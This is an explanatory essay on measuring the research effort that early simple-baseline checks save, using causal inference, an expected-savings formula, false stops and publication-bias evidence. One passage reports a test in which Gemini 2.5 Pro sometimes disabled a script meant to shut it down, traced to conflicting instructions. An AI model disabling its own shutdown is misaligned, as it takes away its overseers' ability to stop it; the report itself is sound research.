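# Measuring the research effort saved by early simple-baseline checks

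## What an early baseline check is and why its savings leave little trace

In machine learning research, a baseline is a simple or standard method that a more complicated method must outperform to be worth having. In an early baseline check, the team runs the baseline before doing most of the work on the complicated method. Many researchers in AI alignment and interpretability (the study of how trained models produce their behaviour) recommend such checks, largely because a bad result in the first week can end a project that would otherwise take months. However, nobody appears to have measured how many hours the practice saves.

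In *Model Baselines Are Important*, the data scientist Eric Ma (2018) described spending about six weeks on a graph neural network, a model that works on nodes and the links between them, to predict how an enzyme cuts RNA. The network never generalised beyond its training samples, although Ma had seen the same kind of model do well on small molecules and proteins. Ma and an engineer then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on some simple features as a baseline. Within three minutes they had a model that generalised and beat the network, and three days later they had an even better one from TPOT, a tool that automatically searches for a good combination of standard methods. They concluded that they could publish the work without the network.

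The same check in week one would have saved about five weeks if Ma had dropped the network on seeing the result and if the baseline had been as good that early. Neither is certain. The network's record on other molecules gave him a decent reason to persist, and a new network that loses to a random forest can easily look like one that needs more tuning. If he had persisted, the early check would have saved nothing. Ma also does not explain where the simple features came from, and six weeks with the data may have helped him choose them. On the other hand, five weeks may be too low, because without the conversation with the engineer Ma might have carried on for months, so even the late check probably saved something. The saving depends on how long he would have continued if the check had come at a different time or not at all, which the durations in his story don't show.

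### Baselines, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Baselines differ in how hard they are to beat. Ma (2017), in *Random Forests*, starts with "dumb" ones, which for a problem with two equally common classes means flipping a coin or always predicting the same class. Ma then tries a standard model that takes little effort. Many people would pick logistic regression, a linear classifier, but Ma prefers a random forest because it doesn't take much longer to train, needs no rescaling of the data and picks up non-linear interactions by itself. Google advises developers to use any existing solution as the first baseline, even if it involves no machine learning. The choice of baseline matters when counting savings, because a project can beat a coin flip and still lose to a random forest. Two teams that both report an early baseline check may therefore have run very different tests.

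Ma published the advice about random forests about six months before the RNA story. He gives no date for the RNA project, so he may have learned the advice from it, or he may have already known the advice and not followed it.

In interpretability, the simple method is often a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers train the probe, a linear classifier, on these activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. They record the activations for examples with and without the property, then fit one weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes were "a really simple, really boring technique" and that they worked.

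A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a more elaborate tool that also works on a model's activations. It is a network that rewrites them as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original activations accurately from the features while keeping nearly all the features at zero on any given input. They don't specify in advance which features it should find. After training, people look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it.

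A probe is therefore a natural baseline for an SAE, but only on tasks where the researcher can name the property beforehand. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, reported that SAEs did worse than probes and other simple methods when his team already knew the concept it wanted, but did well when the team needed hypotheses it had not thought of. Someone who runs a detection test in week one could end an SAE project whose value lay in discovery. That would be a false stop, which means ending a project because of an early baseline result when it would have produced something valuable.

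### The advice as researchers now give it

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes its current practice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks the real goal, and trying the simplest available methods on it. These include prompting, probing, steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour) and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The team advises using more complex methods or designing new ones only after these baselines have failed. It calls this approach "method minimalism" and suggests spending a few days on the easy methods first.

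For exploratory projects, which begin without a task, the team adds a time limit. It aims to get a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and to drop the direction if there is no sign that it is. It advises researchers who want to continue without having found a proxy task to extend only once, and to set a time limit on the extension too. The team's reasons are that interpretability researchers lean towards fancy techniques, which often lose to baselines, and that without a fixed stopping point they can waste many months on work that leads nowhere.

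The baseline check and the two-week limit are separate pieces of advice, though both can end a project early. In a baseline check, a team compares two methods on one task. At the two-week limit, the team asks whether the project has found anything that an objective task can confirm. A project can fail that test without having lost to a baseline, and an estimate of what baseline checks save should leave out projects that stop for this reason.

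The Google DeepMind team describes two weeks as an aggressive target and accepts that some work, such as developing new architectures, needs longer. It also grants that the most important insights may come disproportionately from undirected exploration, which tight limits would cut short, though its members disagree about how much weight this deserves. In one of its examples, a project led by Christina Lu and supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the vague question of what a language model's "Assistant" persona is. The researchers spent a month or two without a crisp goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the persona. The team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. A strict stop after two weeks could have prevented the result, and losses like this would have to be weighed against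 any hours the rule saved elsewhere.

### Two outcomes per project, one of them always missing

Statisticians have a standard way to describe the difficulty in Ma's story. Each project has two possible totals: the hours it would use with an early baseline check, and the hours it would use under usual practice, meaning whatever the team would have done without the check. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, call such quantities potential outcomes, because either could occur but only one will. The effort saved is the usual-practice total minus the early-check total, which includes the hours spent on the check itself.

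| Project | Hours with an early baseline check | Hours under usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| RNA cleavage | *empty* | about six weeks of work, then the baseline |
| Shutdown investigation | known at most to the team | *empty* |
| Project A (invented for illustration) | 60 | *empty* |
| Project B (invented for illustration) | *empty* | 400 |

In the shutdown investigation, a Google DeepMind team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a test environment, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Methods that examine a model's internals took a lot of resources to apply to a model of that class, so the researchers first read the chain of thought and tested their hypotheses by changing the prompt. They found that the model's instructions conflicted and that it always complied once the prompt gave shutdown absolute precedence, and they ended the investigation there. It is unclear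 how long an analysis of the internals would have taken, or whether they would have carried one out.

The 340-hour difference between Project A's 60 hours and Project B's 400 does not measure the saving, because A and B are different projects. A might have been a small one that would have taken 80 hours anyway. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both outcomes, with and without the treatment, on the same unit. *Problem of causal inference* states that, for patients and treatments, at least half of the information needed for an individual effect is missing. For a project that has not yet begun, neither outcome has been observed.

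Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that the unit would respond the same way on another occasion, as a scientist might assume of well-tested laboratory equipment. This assumption suits research projects badly, because a team that has finished a project already knows the result. The other is to estimate an average effect across projects, by comparing the mean hours of projects that made the early check with the mean hours of projects that didn't. That works only if the two groups are comparable. Teams that choose to check early may also be better organised, and would then finish sooner whether or not the check helped.

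The right-hand column also needs a definite meaning. Imbens and Rubin give the example of a woman who got a good job because she went to college. The claim is vague unless we know what she would have done instead, since joining the army and joining an artists' colony lead to different jobs. "Without an early check" is vague in the same way, because it could mean a later check or no check at all. Ma ran his baseline after six weeks, and most teams that hope to publish will probably run one at some point. Moving a check from week six to week one saves less than adding one where there would have been none, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless it states which comparison it makes.

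There is a similar confusion in research on AI tools. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, contrasts a "stopwatch view", which defines time saved as what a clock records, with a "ledger view", which compares two whole workflows, each followed until someone uses the output. Lijo also warns that some apparent savings only move time, for example from the writer to whoever later finds the mistake. The same could happen with baselines. If a team abandons a method after a hasty, buggy comparison, the next team to try it may have to spend the hours the first team saved.

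### Why the records are thin

Most stopped projects go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes failed attempts as tacit knowledge that experienced researchers build up over years and that outsiders cannot consult. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They found little research on systems dropped before deployment, and gathered cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. Insufficient model performance is one of several dozen reasons in their catalogue, which also includes missing data, cost, changed priorities and legal worries. Anyone who finds a stopped project must therefore still establish that the baseline result was what stopped it. A check can also leave no trace in a successful publication. If a team learns in week one that a random forest is good enough and publishes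 that, readers have no way of knowing that the team had planned a neural network.

The work that an early check prevents produces no data. Timesheets, code histories and computing bills cover only the work people did, so they stop when the project does. The closest substitute is the team's plan, but a plan for six months of work is weak evidence that the work would have lasted six months. Without the early check, the team might have spotted the problem in week three, or run the baseline in month two, as it usually does.

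The stories that do circulate are not a representative sample. In *Baselines and Oracles*, a researcher recounts spending two months trying and failing to improve a model's representation of its inputs. A late test with an ideal, handmade representation did not improve performance, which meant that this part of the problem was already solved. (The test used an oracle, a solution with privileged knowledge that shows the upper limit of performance, whereas a baseline shows the lower limit.) The researcher regrets the lost two months and invites readers to send other examples of such techniques being critical to impactful research. That invitation will attract successes, because few people would write in about a check that took two days and changed nothing, and a team that wrongly stopped work because of a check may never find out. Google DeepMind bases its confidence on lessons from many research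 projects, which is better evidence than a single anecdote, but it does not say how many projects or hours were involved.

### The nearest existing studies

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of the hours that projects use with and without an early baseline check, for either human researchers or AI agents. A few studies come close, including *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents on nine prediction tasks with tabular data. One change it tested was adding instructions to establish a validated baseline, run small trials to find the settings that matter most, and then tune those settings. Guidance of this kind improved one agent's scores on seven of the nine tasks. Because the instructions covered both the baseline and tuning, the experiment cannot isolate the baseline's effect. It also cannot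 show how much time was saved, since it measured scores within a fixed two-hour limit. In the paper, "baseline" also seems to mean a first working solution to build on rather than a rival method to beat.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) reports that searches took an average of 32 minutes with a system that plans how AI research agents divide their effort, and 42 minutes with the comparison system, over twelve searches each. The median was 34 minutes for both, so the typical search was no shorter. The systems differed in planning, and the experiment did not test a baseline check.

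The closest parallel is in medicine, where researchers often run a feasibility study before a full clinical trial to find out whether the trial could work. Morgan, Hejdenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do feasibility studies contribute to, or avoid, waste in research?*, sent questionnaires to the leaders of 120 such studies from one British funding programme. They received 89 usable replies and judged 57 of the studies feasible. They also noted that there was little evidence on whether feasibility studies reduce waste or add to it. *Are some feasibility studies more feasible than others?* explains that they could add to it if nearly all of them come out positive, because funders might then do better to go straight to the trials and accept that a few will fail. A baseline check usually takes far less effort than a feasibility study, but it still takes some in every project that passes, and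 the effort saved in the projects it stops has to make up for that.

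## Defining and calculating the hours saved

The effort saved on a single project is the hours it would take under usual practice minus the hours it takes with the early check. This number is negative if the check changes nothing, because the team still spent time on the check.

Someone deciding whether to require early checks needs the average saving across every project the rule would cover, including those where the check changed nothing. Suppose a check takes 15 hours and stops 35 projects out of 100. The other 65 each lose 15 hours, so the median project loses time. The rule could still save thousands of hours in total if the stopped projects would have been long. Researchers asked about their typical project would correctly report that the check took more time than it saved.

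Percentages can mislead in the same way. Lijo recommends comparing total hours with a tool to total hours without it, which is what a manager usually means by a saving. Averaging the ratios for each task instead gives a ten-minute task as much weight as a ten-week one. In Lijo's constructed example, the averaged ratios show the tool adding 21% to the time, while the totals show it cutting the time by 10%, because the tool helps most on long tasks. Early baseline checks probably follow this pattern, since 15 hours is a much larger share of a short project than of a long one.

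### The choice of comparison

In an invented project, a researcher plans to work 100 hours a month for nine months on a method that will never beat the baseline. With an early check, the researcher stops after 15 hours. The effort saved depends on what would have happened without the check.

| Usual practice (invented project) | Hours under usual practice | Effort saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never runs the baseline and completes the plan | 900 | 885 |
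| Runs the baseline at the end of month three and stops | 300 | 285 |
| Runs the baseline at the end of month one and stops | 100 | 85 |

The top row gives the largest figure and is usually the least realistic. For projects that continue, the early check also adds less work than it seems to if the team would have run a baseline later. The team would have had to write most of that code anyway, so the only extra work is updating or repeating the comparison.

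*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined logs from 171 software projects and found that late fixes did not take consistently or substantially more effort than early ones, although software engineers have long believed that they take much more. All the projects used one development method, promoted by the employer of two of the researchers, and repairing a fault is different from abandoning a research method. But the result is a reason to measure the effort lost to a late baseline instead of assuming that delay greatly increases it. Some of what a team builds before a late baseline, such as data sets and evaluation code, may be useful in its next project, in which case the hours spent on it are not wasted.

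The policy can also change which projects a team starts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has worked through the equivalent problem for AI tools. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now writes eight of them a day and still writes four documents. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a speedup of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the increase in the value of the engineer's work lies between the two. The gap is much wider in another METR example, where a code change used to take five hours and now takes one. The two speedups are then 67% and 200%, and the value increases by 124%.

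A team that can rule out a bad idea in a week may start riskier projects. More of these projects will be bound to fail, so the check will stop more of them and appear to save more hours. Some of those hours come from projects the team would never have started without early checks. An estimate should therefore state whether it covers the projects a team would have started anyway or the ones it starts once early checks are routine.

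### Researcher hours, calendar time and compute

An early check can affect hours of work, calendar time and computing costs differently. Training an SAE might occupy processors for a week while the researcher does something else, so cancelling the run would save a lot of compute but hardly any researcher time. Cancelling 300 hours of work brings the end date forward by about two weeks if four people share the work, but by three months if one person does it at 100 hours a month. A 15-hour check can also delay a whole team by a week if everybody waits for the result.

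Lijo reports minutes and money separately because the value of a minute depends on the setting. In Lijo's experiment, having a cheap AI model draft financial briefs and a stronger model review them cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model work alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The same caution applies to baselines, particularly where AI agents write most of the code, because stopping a project may then save mostly compute, and an agent's hour is not worth the same as a researcher's.

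### Treating a false stop as a defect

Lijo's ledger view of whole workflows is meant to capture problems that timing alone misses. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write without AI. One checks the figures against company filings, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Counting only their own time, the second analyst saved 28 minutes more, but left two wrong figures for somebody else to deal with.

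Lijo uses two measures to weigh a tool's speed against the defects it adds. Time saved is one minus the ratio of average time with the tool to average time without it. The excess of escaped defects is the share of finished work containing a defect with the tool, minus the same share without it. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task gives the break-even time for dealing with a defect. In one of Lijo's examples, a tool shortens each task by 18 minutes but adds three defects to every hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if dealing with a defect later takes under 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. Lijo also applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that it handled badly. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without it, but their rate of correct answers was 24.5 percentage points lower, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting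 a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

For baseline checks, a false stop, where a team abandons a good project, can be treated as the defect. Dividing the hours saved per project by the extra false stops per project gives a break-even value in hours. If a lost result is worth more than this, the check loses more than it saves. Only extra false stops count, because teams also abandon good projects under usual practice, and a late baseline can mislead them as easily as an early one.

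The comparison does not extend to how the defects are found. An auditor can check a finished brief for wrong figures, but confirming a false stop usually requires someone to continue the project. The number of false stops is therefore likely to be the least certain part of any estimate.

### The formula and a worked example

Putting these costs and benefits together gives a formula for one project, or for the average project under a policy:

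expected net saving = d·s·R − c − (1 − d)·f·V

- d is the chance that the project is doomed, meaning that its complicated method would never have beaten the baseline.
- s is the chance that the check reveals this and the team stops.
- R is the remaining hours, which a stopped project would still have used under usual practice.
- c is the hours that the check costs.
- f is the chance that the check stops a sound project.
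- V is the net value lost by a false stop, in hours.

V is the value of the finished result, measured in the hours the team would be willing to work for it, minus the hours that finishing it would have taken. If a result is worth 1,900 hours to a team and would have taken another 900 to finish, V is 1,000.

This example uses the invented values d = 0.4, s = 0.8, R = 300, c = 15, f = 0.05 and V = 1,000. It has four possible outcomes.

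| Outcome | Chance | Net hours | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed project, and the team stops | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 300 − 15 = 285 | 91.2 |
| Doomed project, and the check misses it | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | −15 | −1.2 |
| Sound project, and the team stops by mistake | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | −1,000 − 15 = −1,015 | −30.45 |
| Sound project, and the team continues | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | −15 | −8.55 |

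The contributions add up to 51 hours. The formula gives the same total: 96 hours saved by stopping doomed projects, minus 15 for the check and 30 for false stops.

A timesheet would show a larger saving of 96 + 27 − 15 = 108 hours per project. The 27 hours come from false stops, which occur in 3% of projects and each release the 900 hours that the sound project still needed. On a timesheet, these hours look the same as hours saved on doomed projects. But each false stop also loses a result worth 1,900 hours, which averages 57 hours per project and reduces the saving to 51. Calculating savings only from logged hours makes a careless check look better than a careful one, because every mistaken stop adds to the total.

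The break-even value of V is 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's full-time work. This is the 81 hours left after subtracting the time spent on the check, divided by the 0.03 false stops per project. Lijo's method gives the same answer from the timesheet: 108 ÷ 0.03 = 3,600 hours for the finished result, minus the 900 hours needed to finish it. A team that accepts the other five inputs should make the check if it values its typical sound project at less than 2,700 hours.

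The formula overstates the hours saved when a project's value lies in discovery. An SAE project of this kind may never beat a linear probe at detection. The definition of d would then class it as doomed, and the formula would count its remaining hours as saved. The value of what the project would have found should be subtracted from R.

### When a bad result is a good enough reason to stop

Medical statisticians use almost the same formula. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, calculate the net benefit of a diagnostic test as the share of all patients it correctly identifies as ill, minus a weight times the share it wrongly identifies as ill. They also subtract the burden of the test itself, called test harm. Dividing the formula for baseline checks by R turns it into theirs, with V/R as the weight and c/R as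 the test harm. In the worked example the weight is 3.3, so one false stop cancels the benefit of about three correct stops.

Vickers and colleagues get the weight from the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious cancer, but not below it, treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Reversing this reasoning gives a stopping rule for baselines. The team should stop only if the chance that the project is doomed, after seeing the result, is above V/(V + R). With the illustrative numbers, this is 1,000/1,300, or 77%.

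The check in the example passes this test. Out of 100 projects, 35 get a bad result and 32 of those are doomed, which is 91%. If sound projects had a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%, 44 projects would get a bad result and only 73% of them would be doomed. The team should then keep going despite the bad result, and would have done better not to run the check. This seems an important qualification to the advice to drop a method once it has lost to a baseline. If a valuable project is close to finished, V is large and R is small, so dropping it requires very strong evidence.

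### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the net saving for different values of R and f, with the other four inputs unchanged. It assumes that the team always stops when the result is bad.

| Remaining hours (R) | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | −13 | −103 |
| 300 | 75 | 51 | −39 |
| 900 | 267 | 243 | 153 |

With these numbers, R has the largest effect. Raising it from 100 to 900 remaining hours adds 256 hours to the net saving, while raising f from 1% to 20% removes 114 and doubling the time the check takes removes only 15. The values of R match the three versions of usual practice in the invented nine-month project, so the choice of comparison alone can turn a loss of 13 hours into a gain of 243. The best evidence on R would probably come from logs of how long similar projects went on.

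With the other inputs as in the worked example, the check saves time on average only if more than about 22% of projects are doomed. A team that chooses its projects well may have a lower rate.

However, V could outweigh all the other terms. A few research results are worth far more than the typical one, and an average over projects has to include them. If V were 10,000 hours, the check in the worked example would lose a net 219 hours per project, even though it would still stop only 3% of projects by mistake. Teams working on unusual ideas should therefore be more careful about f than the table suggests.

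Some evidence suggests that people often abandon good work. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) studied 16,000 proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The data included abandoned proposals, which most studies of innovation lack. The organisation published 24% of the proposals. A statistical model of the proposers' decisions implied that about 60% were good enough to publish, and that proposers abandoned around two-thirds of the good ones. Abandoning them may have been reasonable, since a published standard may bring only a modest reward and the proposers may have had better things to do.

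This evidence bears on f in two ways. If a team would have dropped most of its sound projects anyway, many false stops lose no extra hours. In the worked example, if the team would later have dropped two-thirds of the wrongly stopped projects, the loss from false stops would fall from 30 hours to about 10. However, the model suggests that good ideas can take a long time to show their quality. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that a good proposal has about a 17% chance of a breakthrough with each revision, which leaves a 57% chance of no breakthrough after three revisions. An early test of a new method could easily fall in that period. But standards proposals are very different from machine learning experiments, and nobody in the study was running baselines. Estimating false stops in AI research would require separate evidence, starting with projects that lost an early comparison and later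 succeeded.

### Which check to run first

A baseline is often one of several things that could end a project. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt considers the best order for tasks that must all succeed. If a researcher does the easy tasks first and a hard one then fails, the work on the easy ones is mostly wasted.

One of Steinhardt's two methods is to choose the order that saves the most time on average. In the example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 240 minutes and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves an expected 24 minutes, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and the hard task can be skipped. Doing the hard task first saves an expected 18 minutes, because there is a 60% chance that it fails and the easy task can be skipped. The easy task should therefore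 come first, but the order would reverse if the hard task took 120 minutes or the easy one had a 95% chance of success.

Steinhardt notes that comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical, because even five tasks can come in 120 orders. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of research on how to order tests, gives a simpler rule for cases where the tasks succeed or fail independently and one failure decides the overall result. The rule divides the time each test takes by its chance of failure and puts the test with the lowest ratio first. The ratio is 30/0.1 = 300 for the easy task and 240/0.6 = 400 for the hard one, so the easy one again comes first.

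The same rule can place a baseline among other checks. In the worked example, the baseline takes 15 hours and stops 35% of projects, so it scores 15/0.35, or about 43. A data inspection that takes five hours and stops 5% of projects (both figures are invented) scores 5/0.05, or 100. The lower score goes first, so the baseline should precede the inspection even though it takes three times as long. This order assumes the two checks are independent, but they may not be, since a broken data set could also spoil the baseline. No such simple rule exists for dependent checks, and finding their best order can be very hard.

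Steinhardt's other method sorts tasks by failure rate. It assumes that a task is equally likely to fail in each minute that it is still going. If a task takes T minutes and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is ln(1/p)/T. The easy task has a rate of about 0.0035 per minute and the hard one about 0.0038, so the hard task should now come first.

The order reverses because the two methods make different assumptions about when a team learns of a failure. Steinhardt's time-saved calculation supposes that the team learns the result only at the end, so starting with the hard task always takes four hours. If failures can appear midway, a hard task that is going to fail will often do so in the first hour or two, so trying it takes less time on average. The reversal makes little practical difference here, since the expected total under the failure-rate assumption is about 169 minutes with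 the hard task first and 170 with the easy task first. Steinhardt says both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong.

The assumption matters much more for R. Suppose that without an early check, the researcher in the worked example would have run the baseline after 300 hours. If nothing could reveal the problem before then, R is 300. But the researcher might notice sooner that the method isn't working. If the chance of noticing is the same every hour and reaches 90% by hour 300, a project with this problem would last about 117 hours on average. Using 117 for R changes the net saving of 51 hours to a net loss of about 7. Estimates of R based on a project plan therefore tend to be too high, because they leave out the chance of stopping early.

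Steinhardt says that sorting tasks by failure rate should improve efficiency by a factor of two to three, but gives no measurements. The examples in the essay show smaller gains. In the better example, a 12-hour task has a 90% chance of success and a two-hour task has a 65% chance. Starting with the shorter task reduces the expected total from 13.8 hours to 9.8, assuming that failures appear only at the end of a task. Projects with more parts could gain more, and so could teams that find quick ways to test a part before building it, as Steinhardt recommends. Baselines, which Steinhardt calls a sanity check, are one such test.

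### What the released hours are worth

The formula treats an hour released from a doomed project as worth one hour of useful research. This is true only if the team spends that hour on something equally valuable. In the worked example, the check releases 108 hours per project but loses results worth 57 hours. If the team's next activity is worth half as much per hour as its usual research, the released time is worth only 54 hours, and the check causes a net loss of 3 hours per project. To break even, a released hour has to be worth about 53% of a usual research hour.

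There seems to be no direct evidence on this for baseline checks, but several studies have looked at time saved by AI tools. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. The correlation between the time they saved and the change in their output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people took most of the saved time as leisure during working hours. Time used that way would not count as research gained.

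A randomized experiment supports the same conclusion. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft and the US National Bureau of Economic Research studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies. Active users of the AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week, and the researchers found no clear sign that they spent this time on other tasks.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academic researchers. The median respondent said AI tools had made their work three times as fast, but the median reported increase in its value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that have become quick but were never very important. METR's example is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. These figures are self-reported, and METR warns that people tend to overestimate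 such gains.

Kwa (2026), writing for METR, discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. In Kwa's models, a researcher's output still more than doubles, so it would be wrong to assume that saved time is worth nothing.

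It is unclear how far these findings carry over to stopped projects. AI tools often save a few minutes at a time, which are easy to lose during the day. Stopping a project frees weeks at once, and the researcher will normally have to start another. The value of the freed time then depends on how good the next idea is and how soon the researcher finds it. Steinhardt reports that since he learned to rule out ideas early, his usual bottleneck has been thinking of ideas rather than carrying them out. A researcher in that position would spend part of the freed time looking for a project, while one with a list of promising projects could start the next one the same week.

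## Counting the stopped projects that were never published

Estimating how often a check stops a project requires a count of stopped projects, and published papers are a poor source for that count. A team that drops a project after 15 hours usually has nothing to write up, but a project that fails after six months has often produced enough for a paper, including a data set, working code, many experiments and perhaps an explanation of the failure. Publications therefore miss early stops, which are where the effort is saved, far more often than late ones.

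In a hypothetical set of 100 projects with the same rates as the worked example, 40 would fail if they continued. The check stops 32 of these early, and the other 8 continue until they fail. It also mistakenly stops 3 of the 60 sound projects. Suppose teams publish 5% of early stops and 50% of late failures.

| Outcome (invented example) | Projects | Chance of publication | Expected publications |
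|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed, stopped early | 32 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Doomed, ran on and failed | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| Sound, stopped by mistake | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |

Readers would see about 1.6 early stops of doomed projects and 4 late failures, so they might conclude that early checks catch 29% of doomed projects, when the true figure is 80%. They would almost never see a false stop, and about one time in six they would see no early stops of any kind.

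If the two publication rates were known, dividing each published count by its rate would correct the distortion, giving 1.6/0.05 = 32 and 4/0.5 = 8. But nobody appears to have measured these rates for machine learning projects, and the correction is very sensitive to the lower one. Assuming 2% instead of 5% would raise the estimate of early stops from 32 to 80.

There is good reason to expect that few projects stopped early are published. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 surveys of researchers with unpublished work. In the median survey, the researchers had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies to a journal. They most often gave lack of time or low priority as the reason (a median of 33%), ahead of incomplete studies (15%) and unimportant or negative results (12%). All three reasons could easily apply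 to a project stopped in its first week because a simple baseline did better.

Faster outlets help only a little in getting stopped projects published. In *When goodbye comes too soon*, Hagenauer, Winham and colleagues (2025) list places that accept unfinished work, including repositories that release it within days. They also warn that collecting co-authors' approval and conflict-of-interest statements can take several weeks, so publishing a project that stopped after 15 hours can take longer than the project did.

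When an early baseline check gives a negative result, it shows that a new method fails to beat existing ones. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the machine learning community respects this kind of result less, and publishes it less often, than a finding that an established method works worse than people expected.

A doomed project can also be published as a success. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Some of the 8 invented projects that continued could be published this way, and a reader would count them as sound.

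### What registers show in other fields

Medical researchers can measure how many stopped trials go unpublished, because an ethics committee must approve a trial's protocol (its detailed plan) before any patient takes part. The committee's files therefore include trials that later stopped. *Prevalence, characteristics, and publication of discontinued randomized trials* (Kasenda et al., 2014) used the files of six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada to follow 1,017 trials approved between 2000 and 2003. After a median of 11.6 years, 253 trials (24.9%) had stopped early, most often because too few patients joined. Of the stopped trials, 55.1% remained unpublished, compared with 33.6% of the completed ones.

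Researchers were thus about one and a half times as likely to publish a completed trial as a discontinued one. In the invented example, the gap between late failures and early stops is tenfold. The medical figure does not show that tenfold is too high, because a discontinued trial has usually taken far more work than a one-week project.

The files were also incomplete, because investigators had told the ethics committees about only 96 of the 253 discontinuations (38%). Kasenda and colleagues identified the others by searching the literature and surveying the investigators. To count stopped projects, someone therefore has to list projects when they start and later ask what happened to them.

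In a newer cohort, whether a trial's results were public depended on why it stopped. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 trials approved in 2016 in the same three countries and the UK. About eight and a half years later, 108 (31.1%) had stopped early. Results were publicly available for 74 of these (69%), compared with 85% of the rest.

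| Reason for stopping | Trials | Results available |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recruitment | 49 | 30 (61%) |
| Organisational or strategic reasons | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Futility | 12 | 12 (100%) |

A trial stops for futility when its results so far suggest that it is unlikely to show a benefit, which is probably the closest medical equivalent of losing to a baseline. Surprisingly, these trials were the most visible, but companies sponsored all 12 of them. Companies posted results in a public trial register for 84.5% of their trials, compared with 10.2% for other sponsors. Only 8 of the 12 trials led to a journal article. Alignment researchers have no such register, so projects they stop for similar reasons are likely to be much harder to find.

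*Profiles of research waste in randomized clinical trials* (2026) covers 240 breast cancer trials, published and unpublished. Of all the trials, 18.8% had stopped early, compared with 7.0% of the published ones. An estimate based only on journals would therefore have been well under half the true rate.

All of these trials got further than a project that stops after a baseline check. Speich and colleagues excluded trials that never enrolled a patient, and an older survey suggests that this can leave out a lot of stopped work. Researchers in Oxford followed up 720 protocols that the local ethics committee had approved between 1984 and 1987, covering laboratory and observational studies as well as trials. They obtained information on 487. By May 1990, 59% of these were complete, 21% had never started, 12% had been abandoned or suspended, and the rest were still in progress.

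Studies that never started outnumbered abandoned ones by almost two to one. Lack of funding was the most common reason for not starting, and trouble recruiting participants was the main reason for abandoning a study. An alignment project that ended in its first week could fall into either group, depending on what the person counting treats as a start.

Some evidence from astronomy suggests that small projects are less likely to result in a published paper. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) has a record of every programme to which it grants telescope time. In *The ESO Survey of Non-Publishing Programmes*, Patat, Boffin and colleagues (2018) examined 2,716 programmes scheduled between 2006 and 2013 and found no refereed paper from 47.1% of them by April 2016. Among programmes that observatory staff carried out for the astronomers, 39.5% of those in the quarter with the least telescope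 time produced a paper, compared with 61.3% in the quarter with the most. For programmes where the astronomers travelled to the telescope, the corresponding figures were 50.5% and 68.9%.

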